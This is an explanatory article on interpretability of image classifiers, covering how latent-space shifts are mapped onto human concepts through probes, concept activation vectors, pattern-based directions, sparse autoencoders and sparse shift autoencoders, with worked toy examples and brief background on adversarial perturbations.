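# Mapping latent shifts onto changes of concept in image models

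## What does it mean to map a latent shift onto a change of concept?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, horse or fire truck. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network has many layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. When the picture changes, these inner lists change too. Mapping a latent shift onto a change of concept means describing the change in one of these lists in terms a person can understand, such as more stripes or less mane. The scores alone show that the prediction changed from horse to zebra, but not which property of the picture, as the network encodes it, caused the change.

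*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an interpretation as a function from the vector space a model works in to the one people think in. The axes of the model's space are quantities such as pixel values and neuron outputs, and the axes of the human space are concepts. The function may fail on some inputs and still count as an interpretation, and it will never cover every concept a person might have.

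### A network in two parts

Splitting an image classifier at one layer gives two functions. The first, f, turns an image x into the layer's activation, a list of numbers h = f(x). The second, g, turns h into class scores. If no connection bypasses the split, g gets all its information about the image from h, so a single layer is a sensible place to look for the reasons behind a prediction.

A layer's latent space is the set of all its possible activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as having one dimension per neuron, so each image is one point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from the 512 activations in the layer just before them.

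At that last layer, g gives each class k a score equal, leaving aside a constant, to the dot product w_k · h, where w_k is the class's weight vector (matching entries are multiplied, and the results are added). The margin of class k over class j is (w_k − w_j) · h, and the prediction between the two flips when this number changes sign. If the network is cut earlier, g contains further layers with non-linear steps, so the scores are no longer a sum of separate contributions from the entries of h.

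A latent shift, written Δh, is the difference between two activations of the same layer. An induced shift comes from changing the image and running both versions through f, so that Δh = f(x′) − f(x). We can also leave the image alone, add a vector directly to h, and run g on the result, which makes an imposed shift. Kim and colleagues use an imposed shift when they add a tiny multiple of a "striped" vector to the activation of a zebra photograph and compute how fast the zebra score rises.

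An imposed shift isolates one direction exactly, but there may be no image whose activation equals the result, in which case g receives an input that f never produces. An induced shift always comes from an actual array of pixels, but it tends to mix several changes at once. Findings about one kind of shift therefore need checking before anyone applies them to the other.

### Concepts, components and directions

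A concept is a property that a person can name. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives the examples "wearing a hat", "being a taxi" and "being yellow". Researchers often specify a concept with example images instead of a definition, and for some experiments Kim and colleagues used about 30 images from a search engine. A component is a direction in latent space that an algorithm extracts from activations without labels. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues also call such directions concepts, but warn that people cannot always interpret them. It is safer to keep the two terms separate, because researchers have to inspect a component to find out whether it matches any concept.

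The simplest place a concept could sit in a latent space is a single neuron, one entry of the list. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports single units that match the concept "tree" in networks that classify or generate scenes, although nobody had taught those networks the concept. A direction is more general, because it is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which only one entry changes.

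The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a general claim. In the form that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give it, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here v_j is the direction of concept j and a_j is how strongly the image has that concept. For example, a photograph of the Matterhorn would lie far along the directions for tallness, pyramid and peak. If two images differ only in concept j, by an amount k, subtracting their activations cancels every other term and leaves Δh ≈ k v_j, a shift along one direction.

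Real pairs of images seldom differ in only one concept. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) write the latent shift as Δh = A Δc, where Δc lists the change in every concept and the columns of the matrix A are the concept directions. They work with text, but the same algebra applies to images. In one of their examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three of the five concepts. Mapping a latent shift onto concepts means recovering Δc from Δh alone.

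A concept's readout direction is a vector whose dot product with h measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, each can serve as its own readout direction. But a layer often represents more concepts or components than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. This is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, an increase in one concept produces a false signal, called interference, in the readout of another.

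The linear representation hypothesis owes much of its appeal to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", but even there the evidence is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature by a linear direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. Certain language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature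 and dataset. That seems right, and it means that evidence about sentiment in a language model does not justify a direction for stripes in a classifier.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran a broad, direct test for images in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They examined 46 vision encoders (networks that turn images into activations for other systems to use) and ten changes of concept, including two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, they paired images on either side of the change so that the activations in each pair were as close together as possible, to hold everything but the concept roughly fixed. They then averaged all the resulting shifts but one and measured the cosine between that average and the shift left out, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They used randomly chosen pairs as the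 baseline.

Within a single kind of image, 99.1% of the tests beat the baseline, but across kinds only 52.2% did. For example, the direction from two to three in handwritten digits often failed to match the one in photographs of raised fingers. Results varied greatly by concept. The change from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests, while the change from dry to wet did so in 18.3%. Results also depended on the model. For "two to three", 8 of the 12 crossings from one kind of image to another were no better than chance in one classifier trained on labels, but none were at chance in a CLIP model, which is trained to match images with captions.

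A cosine can also beat the baseline and still be low. In the label-trained classifier, the average cosine for handwritten digits was 0.45, and a shift with that cosine has only about a fifth of its squared length along the shared direction. Some of the remainder must come from the pairing, since a handwritten 2 and the 3 it is paired with always differ in other ways too, but it is hard to say how much. On this evidence, treating a change of concept as a single direction is a fair approximation within one kind of picture but risky beyond it.

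### Adversarial examples

The mapping is of special interest when a prediction changes for no reason a person can see. Suppose a perturbation δ, a change to the pixels no larger than a stated limit ε, is added to an image x. If this changes the prediction but not what a person sees, x + δ is an adversarial example. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

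The standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the true class y. The sign of its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each step changes every pixel value by the same small amount α. Π then limits each value to within ε of its value in the original image. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the class that the attacker wants. The method needs access to the network's gradients.

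In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the main argument for using PGD as the standard attack for measuring robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and it found different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments don't prove this, but their method of training networks on adversarial examples generated by PGD remains the basis of most defenses.

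Those defenses help but don't solve the problem. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has an accuracy of 93.6%. This falls to 75.28% when a standard set of attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four strong defended classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their accuracy falls from 71.0–79.7% to 46.5–63.9% when PGD can change each pixel value by up to 4 steps.

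Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the images, agreed with the people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these images were built to be contentious. Still, a network that resists small perturbations may categorize images differently from people, and its internal directions may not match human concepts either.

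### A zebra and a horse

Suppose a classifier's last layer has only two dimensions, one for stripes and one for mane. In this invented example, a photograph of a horse has the activation h = (0.5, 2), which means few stripes and plenty of mane. The zebra weights are (2, 1) and the horse weights are (0, 2), so the zebra score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3, the horse score is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4, and the classifier predicts horse. Now suppose a change to the image shifts the activation by Δh = (0.8, −0.1).

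| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.5 | +0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mane | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Zebra score | 3.0 | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| Horse score | 4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Margin, zebra minus horse | −1.0 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

The margin changes sign and the prediction becomes zebra. Subtracting the horse weights from the zebra weights gives (2, −1), and multiplying this by the shift entry by entry gives each concept's contribution to the change in margin. Stripes contribute 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Mane contributes −1 × −0.1 = 0.1, which is positive because mane counts more for horse than for zebra and the shift slightly reduces it. The two contributions add up to the full change of 1.7.

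The arithmetic is the same whether someone painted stripes on the horse or PGD altered the pixels invisibly. In the second case a person still sees a plain horse, so "more stripes" describes only the activation.

### Describing, naming and explaining

A sentence such as "the image gained stripes, and so the prediction became zebra" can rest on three claims of increasing strength, and people can easily mistake evidence for the weakest claim as support for the other two.

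The weakest claim is that the mapping describes the shift, meaning that some weighted sum of directions from a chosen dictionary comes close to Δh. The leftover error measures how close. A small error can be easy to achieve. In two dimensions, any two directions that are not parallel can rebuild any shift exactly, and in a layer of 512 numbers, so can any 512 directions if none is a weighted sum of the others. A description starts to be informative when it needs only a few directions out of many.

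A mapping names the shift correctly if the amount it assigns to "stripes" tracks stripes. Good reconstruction cannot establish this. For example, the earlier shift (0.8, −0.1) can be described using the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead of the two axes. It is exactly 0.35 of the first plus 0.45 of the second, and their contributions to the margin, 0.35 and 1.35, add up to the same 1.7. The shift and the scores give no reason to prefer either description. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that, even assuming concepts are linear, fitting the shifts recovers the changes of concept only up to an arbitrary invertible mixing. To avoid this mixing, they require the pairs to vary in sufficiently diverse combinations of concepts, and the method to explain each pair with as few changes as possible. If stripes and mane always changed together, there would be no way to separate them.

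Labels chosen by a person can also fail to match the concept a network uses. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (linear classifiers trained on the activations) told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The network had encoded the information, but under a concept the researchers had not tried first.

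The strongest claim is that the named change explains the decision, which requires the output to depend on that change. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (a linear readout can recover the concept from the activation) from its use (later computation relies on it), and they point out that probes test only formation. If the toy classifier had a third dimension for grass, with a weight of 1 for both classes, and the shift were (0.8, −0.1, 3), grass would make up 93% of the squared length of the shift. But it would raise both scores by 3 and leave the margin unchanged. A mapping that reported "much more grass" would describe most of the shift, and might name it correctly, but would not explain why the decision flipped.

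We can check the mapping by imposing one part of the original shift at a time. Adding only the change in mane gives an activation of (0.5, 1.9) and scores of 2.9 for zebra and 3.8 for horse, so the prediction stays horse. Adding only the change in stripes gives scores of 4.6 for zebra and 4 for horse, so the prediction changes to zebra. With a linear last layer, this check only repeats the arithmetic of the table. At an earlier layer, where g is non-linear, the effects of the parts on the scores may not add up to the effect of the whole shift, and the result can differ from what the size of each part would suggest.

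## How are concept directions found?

The zebra and horse example assumed that one axis of the latent space stood for stripes and the other for mane. In a real layer, nobody knows beforehand which directions stand for which concepts, so researchers have to estimate them from data. They may start from labeled images, words, unlabeled activations, or pairs of inputs. The starting point matters because a direction that detects a concept well can still predict poorly how the activation moves when the concept changes.

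### From labeled images

A linear probe needs images that somebody has sorted into those with the concept (label t = 1) and those without it (t = 0). Each image gives an activation h. Training then adjusts a weight vector w and a constant b until w · h + b predicts the label as well as it can. One version, ridge regression, minimizes

Σᵢ (tᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. A support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for this job, instead looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The output is a readout direction, w, along with its accuracy on images held back from training. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the later layers use the concept.

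Kim and colleagues added a step that addresses use. To get a concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, run both sets up to the chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations. The CAV, v, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length one. So far this is an ordinary probe. But instead of reading the concept with v, they move along it and watch the class score. The sensitivity of class k to concept C for an image x is

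S_{C,k}(x) = lim_{ε→0} [ g_k(h + εv) − g_k(h) ] / ε = ∇g_k(h) · v

Here g_k is the part of the network that turns the activation h into the score for class k, and ∇g_k(h) is the gradient of that score. A positive value means that a tiny imposed shift toward "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") turns these values into one number for the class, the fraction of its images with positive sensitivity:

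TCAV = |{x in class k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0}| / |{x in class k}|

In the zebra and horse example, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, 1) for every image. The score's sensitivity to stripes, the direction (1, 0), is always 2, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1. The sensitivity to mane is always 1, so mane also gets a TCAV score of 1 for zebra, even though more mane moves the prediction toward horse. This happens because the formula uses only the zebra score, while a flip depends on the difference between the two class scores. To study a flip, we can replace g_k with g_k − g_j, which gives a sensitivity to mane of −1.

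The same example shows two other limits of the TCAV score. When the last layer is linear, the sensitivity is the same for all images, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values arise only at earlier layers. The score also counts only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes, so a concept that barely affects any image can score as high as one that strongly affects every image. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes instead.

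Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep the result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out meaningless directions (CAVs can vary a good deal with the random images), but it is less effective when the CAVs are wrong in the same way each time. For example, if most of the striped photographs show clothing, all 500 CAVs will partly represent clothing as well as stripes.

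*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* used a CAV trained on pictures of CEOs to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. With a CAV for "model women", the top three pictures of neckties all showed women wearing them. The directions had clearly captured something about their examples, but that included clothes and other things that appeared with the concept. A partial remedy is to choose the negative images more carefully. A relative CAV for stripes uses dotted and meshed textures as negatives instead of random photographs, so that whatever the textures have in common tends to cancel. The resulting direction describes a change from dotted or meshed to striped, not the addition of stripes to a plain surface.

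### From words

Collecting photographs for every concept is slow, so *Text2Concept*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, uses a phrase instead. It relies on CLIP, whose image and text encoders place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. A phrase such as "red food" therefore already has a vector in that space, and the remaining problem is to connect an ordinary vision encoder to CLIP's space.

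One method measures a concept described by a phrase, using a single linear layer that maps an ordinary image encoder's activations into CLIP's space. The layer is trained on the ImageNet training images to predict the activation of CLIP's image encoder from that of the ordinary encoder. The phrase is inserted into several templates ("a photo of …"), each is run through CLIP's text encoder, and the results are averaged into one concept vector t. To measure the concept in a new image, the linear layer maps the image's activation h into CLIP's space, where it is compared with t by cosine similarity. The layer has to be trained only once per encoder, after which adding a concept takes almost no compute.

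The method gives a readout direction in the original encoder too. If the linear layer computes Mh + m, then the dot product with t changes under a latent shift by

t · (MΔh) = (Mᵀt) · Δh

so Mᵀt is the vector that reads the concept from a shift. (The cosine also divides by the length of the mapped activation, which this leaves out.)

Moayeri and colleagues tested the vectors by using them as classifiers. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting images into 17 broad categories. On a dataset with 28 annotated attributes, a ResNet-50 with text-derived vectors reached an average AUROC of 0.8, meaning an image with the attribute outscored one without it about 80% of the time. When they fitted a linear classifier to these attribute scores alone, it classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attributes.

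These are good results for a method that uses no example images of the concept, but with an AUROC of 0.8, many individual images are still misclassified. An error may come from how CLIP represents the phrase, from the linear layer, or from the encoder under study, and we can't tell which from the reading alone. Moayeri and colleagues also found that training a layer to map from the encoder to CLIP works better than training one to map from CLIP to the encoder. The latter mapping matters for imposing a shift because it would place the phrase directly in the encoder's own latent space.

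Concept directions can be found more directly in models that take text as input. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), the direction for a word such as "Jupiter" is the activation at the word's position in the text, minus the mean activation for 100 baseline words. This method does not work for image classifiers, which have no text input.

### Why reading a concept differs from moving along it

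Probes, CAVs and the mapped text vectors are all designed to read a concept from an activation. Describing a latent shift instead requires the direction in which the activation moves when the concept gets stronger. The two directions are the same if all concept directions are at right angles to each other, but generally differ otherwise.

If a layer has two dimensions and two concepts with unit-length directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the directions is 0.6. If the image changes so that only concept b increases, by one unit, the latent shift is (0.6, 0.8). Reading concept a by taking the dot product of this shift with a's own direction gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that a increased as well. The correct readout for a is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with a and 0 with b. The correct readout for b is (0, 1.25), whose dot product is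 0 with a and 1 with b. If the concept directions are the columns of a square matrix, the readout directions are the rows of its inverse, so the right readout for one concept depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and use the readout (1, −0.75) for an imposed shift, hoping to add some of concept a. This vector equals about 1.56 a − 0.94 b, so it adds a but also removes a large amount of b. If the network's score depends on b, the sensitivity formula will attribute some of the effect of removing b to a.

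Trained classifiers tend toward readout directions because they are trained to separate the two groups. In the example, suppose b varies widely from image to image, regardless of whether a is present, and there is little other noise. The best way to detect a is then to cancel out b, so the classifier ends up near (1, −0.75). *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) calls such a vector a filter and the unrelated variation a distractor. It borrows the argument from neuroimaging, where researchers had been misreading classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

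Their remedy is to turn the regression around. A probe predicts the label from the activation. A pattern-based CAV, p, comes from predicting the activation from the label:

minimize Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − tᵢp − c‖²

With labels of 0 and 1, the solution is the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it, and it requires no tuning. Variation unrelated to the label averages out, so in the example the difference of means equals a. The pattern also remains correct when neurons have very different scales. If one neuron's values are multiplied by 1,000, its component of any latent shift and its entry in the pattern both grow by that factor, whereas its weight in a logistic regression (another kind of linear probe) shrinks by that factor.

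To test this, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true directions they could measure. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. They ran each picture through the model with and without the concept, and took the induced shift as the true direction for that picture. In VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern had a higher average cosine with the true direction than the SVM's weight vector did, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM better separated images with the concept from images without it, as the argument predicts.

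The difference also affects TCAV scores. Each class of cartoon bird had exactly one defining part, so a network that classified the birds well had to depend on that part, and the TCAV score should have been as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-based CAVs gave that result for both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Ordinary CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5, although most of them detected the part with more than 90% accuracy on new images. A CAV can therefore pass the usual accuracy check and still give a misleading sensitivity. In ResNet-18, however, every type of CAV gave a perfect score.

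Another experiment measured how much the choice matters when the direction is used to correct a network. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in the training data, so the networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. To remove this shortcut, they continued training with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp CAV, then tested the networks on images that all had timestamps.

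| Network | No correction | SVM direction | Pattern direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 73% |

The gain is very large for VGG16, though accuracy on clean images falls by two points. It is smaller for the other networks, and for the vision transformer a CAV from logistic regression reached 72%, practically the same as the pattern. On band-aids, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, all the methods were within a few points of one another. The pattern is the better default for describing or imposing a shift, but the size of the benefit depends on the network and the concept. For detecting a concept, Pahde and colleagues recommend the ordinary classifier.

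The difference of means also has a weakness, because it cancels other concepts only if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose that b is present in 80% of the images with a and in 30% of those without it. The difference of means is then a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4), which contains half a unit of b. A classifier trained on the same images would still find a direction close to (1, −0.75), as long as there was little other noise. Pahde and colleagues list the separation of correlated concepts as future work. Until someone solves this problem, balanced example sets matter more for the pattern than for the probe.

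### From activations without labels

Methods that use labels or words can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. The alternative is to gather activations from many images, stack them as the rows of a matrix H, and use an algorithm to find directions that reconstruct H well. These directions are called components, and each algorithm makes a different assumption about their structure.

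Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for k directions of length one, all at right angles, that capture as much of the variance in the activations as possible. Equivalently, after subtracting the mean activation, it minimizes

‖H − HVVᵀ‖², subject to VᵀV = I

where the columns of V are the directions. The solution is quick to compute and, apart from ties and signs, unique. But the right angles come from the method, not from the network. In the two-concept example, if a and b vary independently and by equal amounts, the first principal component lies along a + b = (1.6, 0.8) and the second along a − b = (0.4, −0.8). Those two are indeed at right angles. They stand for "both concepts together" and "one concept instead of the other", and a shift in b alone shows up as half of the first minus half of the second.

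Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) gives up right angles and demands instead that nothing be negative:

minimize ‖H − UW‖², subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each row of W is a component, and each row of U lists how much of every component an image contains. Because the components cannot cancel each other out, they often resemble parts, such as a wheel or a patch of sky. NMF needs activations that are never negative. This holds after ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero, but not in EfficientNet, which uses a different function. NMF also cannot represent a concept that lowers some neurons' activations while raising others. Latent shifts usually contain negative numbers, so we have to apply NMF to the two activations separately and then subtract one list of amounts from the other.

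PCA can't return more components than the layer has dimensions, and NMF has little to offer at that point, since the individual neurons already rebuild the activations perfectly. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed for this case. It computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

and a typical version minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The list z can be many times longer than h. The second term, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries to zero, so that each activation is a sum of a few columns of W_d. Other versions simply keep the few largest entries and discard the rest.

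An SAE has separate weights for reading and writing. The rows of the encoder W_e are readout directions, and the columns of the decoder W_d are candidate concept directions. For the two-concept example, an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and a decoder with the columns a and b would be exactly right. In superposition, no set of readouts can cancel all the overlaps, but the ReLU and the constants b_e can set small false signals to zero. Researchers developed SAEs mostly on language models, but some have since applied them to vision encoders. PatchSAE, for example, applies one to individual image patches.

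The main weakness is that dictionaries with equally low reconstruction error can differ. The encoder can also fail to find the sparsest description of an activation, which is a hard problem that needs a separate search for each image. Joshi and colleagues cite a proof that one linear layer followed by a simple non-linear function can't always solve it, even if the dictionary is recoverable.

### Learning both directions together

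Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for a readout direction and a concept direction for each component at the same time, without labels and without reconstructing the activations. They work on patches, treating a convolutional layer's activation at each image position as a separate point.

Each component i begins as a detector with a readout direction wᵢ and a threshold bᵢ, which fires on a patch if wᵢ · h exceeds bᵢ. Training favors detectors that give clear yes-or-no answers and that leave only a few firing on any one patch, and it penalizes detectors that fire almost everywhere or almost nowhere. The concept direction then follows from the reading zᵢ = wᵢ · h:

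sᵢ = cov(h, zᵢ) / var(zᵢ)

This method applies the pattern idea again, but uses the detector's output instead of a label. The calculation includes only patches on which the detector fires, because mutually exclusive concepts would otherwise distort it. A patch that shows a car is less likely to show a tree, so if all patches were included, the direction for "car" would point partly away from "tree".

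Two further conditions tie the directions to one another and to the network. The first penalizes any overlap between the readout of one component and the concept direction of another; (1, −0.75) was correct because it had no such overlap. The second shifts all the patches of an image until every detector is at its threshold, runs the rest of the network, and penalizes a confident prediction. It rests on the reasonable hypothesis that the network's prediction should be ambiguous when every concept in the image is ambiguous. This penalty helps steer the search toward components that affect the output.

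On synthetic data with three concepts in eight dimensions, the method recovered the true directions. Its readings had an error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 5, which rose to 0.31 without the overlap penalty. The true directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered the pixels of real images to strengthen a detector's reading and recorded which way the activation moved. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the concept directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. This result is encouraging because the test compares the directions with induced shifts, but heavily optimized images are not typical photographs.

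They also compared the method with PCA and NMF on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Each method produced 384 directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space. Coverage is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires. Precision is the share of a detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of a concept's patches on which its detector fires. Influence measures how strongly, on average, moving along a direction affects the class predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

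| Directions | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 72% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 57% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Encoding-decoding pairs | 86% | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The pairs are much more precise, but all three methods miss more than three-quarters of the patches that show the concept. The ranking is reversed in the last column, where the directions that are easiest to name have the least influence. This is probably because a PCA direction mixes many concepts, so moving along it changes several things that the network uses. Someone who wants to say what changed in an image would choose the pairs, while someone who only wants a few directions that affect the output might prefer PCA.

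Pahde and colleagues compared unlabeled and labeled methods on their timestamp data. The best direction from CRAFT, a tool based on NMF, was closer to the true timestamp direction than the SVM's weight vector was, but not as close as the pattern. They could identify the best CRAFT direction only because they already knew the true one. Ordinarily, a person would have to look through all the components for one that matched the concept, and there might not be one.

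### How components get their names

People usually name a component by looking at the images or patches that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. This takes a long time with hundreds or thousands of components, and different people may interpret the same images differently.

Network Dissection uses annotated images to label components automatically. It marks the areas where a component is strongly active, compares them with areas people have outlined and labeled, and assigns the label with the greatest overlap. The overlap is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Doumanoglou and colleagues used a collection of 63,000 images with 1,197 labeled concepts and counted a component as interpretable if the overlap exceeded 0.04. By this standard, 407 of 512 learned components in the ResNet-18 were interpretable,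 with 269 different labels among them. In the same layer, 414 individual neurons were interpretable, but they had only 204 different labels.

An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, because a component could meet it and still be active mostly in places unrelated to its name. The results also reflect what the annotators chose to label and what the network was trained for. Of the 269 labels, 165 were scenes, four were materials, and one was a color.

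Vision-language models remove the need for a fixed list. SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) uses a model such as CLIP to encode the images that activate a component most strongly, then averages the encodings to give the component a position in that model's space. People can then search the components with a phrase, or label each one with the phrase closest to it. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), the longer version of Text2Concept, describes a method that needs no example images. It maps a direction straight into CLIP's space and has a language model produce text that fits. For the weight vectors of ImageNet classes in three vision models, the text appeared to describe the right class in more than 92% of cases. This task is easier than naming components, however, because every class vector is known to represent something with a name.

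A name based on a component's strongest activations describes what the component responds to at its peak, but a latent shift may raise its activation only from low to moderate. A component that peaks on zebras could also respond weakly to fences, blinds and corduroy, so a small increase in its activation would not be enough evidence to report "more zebra".

### From pairs of inputs

The methods so far learn directions from activations and apply them to shifts afterward. Sparse shift autoencoders skip that step by learning from the shifts themselves. Joshi and colleagues take two inputs, subtract their activations, and train a small linear model to rebuild the difference Δh from a short list of estimated concept changes:

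Δĉ = W_e(Δh − b_d) + b_e, Δĥ = W_d Δĉ + b_d

Training minimizes the average of ‖Δh − Δĥ‖², subject to a limit β on the average number of non-zero entries in Δĉ. A count of non-zero entries has no useful gradient, so in practice training limits the sum of absolute values instead. Training doesn't require labels for which concepts changed in a pair, or how many. There is no ReLU, because a concept can decrease as well as increase.

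Working with differences also eases the problem of superposition. Concepts that stay the same within each pair cancel out, so only the concepts that vary have to fit into the layer's dimensions.

The theorem says that, under four assumptions, the best solution recovers every varying concept's direction, except that the order, the scale and the sign of the directions remain open. (A method with this property is called identifiable.) The assumptions are:

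1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions.
3. The changes in the data are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
4. For every varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, instead of taking a few set values.

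The first three assumptions alone still allow arbitrary mixing, but the fourth, together with the limit on the number of changes, rules it out. In the earlier example with a and b, some pairs might differ only in a, some only in b, and some in both. A pair that differs only in b needs one entry with the true directions but two with the mixed directions a + b and a − b (half of the first and minus half of the second). The mixed dictionary uses one fewer entry when a and b change by exactly equal amounts, but such pairs almost never occur if the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The mixed description is therefore longer on average, so a limit set to the true average number of changes excludes it.

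That limit is hard to meet because the theorem requires β to equal the true average, which nobody knows for real data. The theorem also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known. In their experiments on language models, Joshi and colleagues instead gave the list as many entries as the activation. When they tested longer lists, the match with the true concepts fell substantially, although the directions became better at changing the activation as intended.

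The sparse shift autoencoder was tested on the final layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Its score was the correlation between the learned entries and the true concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. Its lead over ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was clearest when two concepts were correlated in the data. In that case, it scored 0.90 on Gemma, compared with 0.58 for the best ordinary SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe with access to the labels. When only one concept ever changed, the lead over the best SAE was much smaller, 0.91 against 0.86. On prompts about refusing requests, the two were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.61, and the probe scored far higher, at 0.90.

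The algebra doesn't depend on the input being text, and for images, a picture and an altered copy of it make an obvious pair. But the scores come from language models, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers. The first assumption is the most doubtful for images. Sonthalia and colleagues often found that a concept's direction fails to carry over from one kind of picture to another. When that happens, no single matrix A describes both kinds, and the theorem can hold at best within one of them. Altered copies can also violate the fourth assumption, for instance if every edit that adds stripes also raises the contrast.

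## How is a shift divided among concepts, and how is the result tested?

Once we have a set of concept directions, we can use it to describe the shift between two particular images, such as a photograph of a horse and an altered copy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations h and h′ at the same layer.
2. Subtract them to get Δh = h′ − h.
3. Find the amounts Δc₁ to Δc_M for which the weighted sum of the M concept directions comes closest to Δh.
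4. Record whatever is left over as a separate entry, the residual r.

The result is

Δh = Δc₁v₁ + … + Δc_M v_M + r

If no direction is a weighted sum of the others, step 3 is ordinary least squares. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, the solution is

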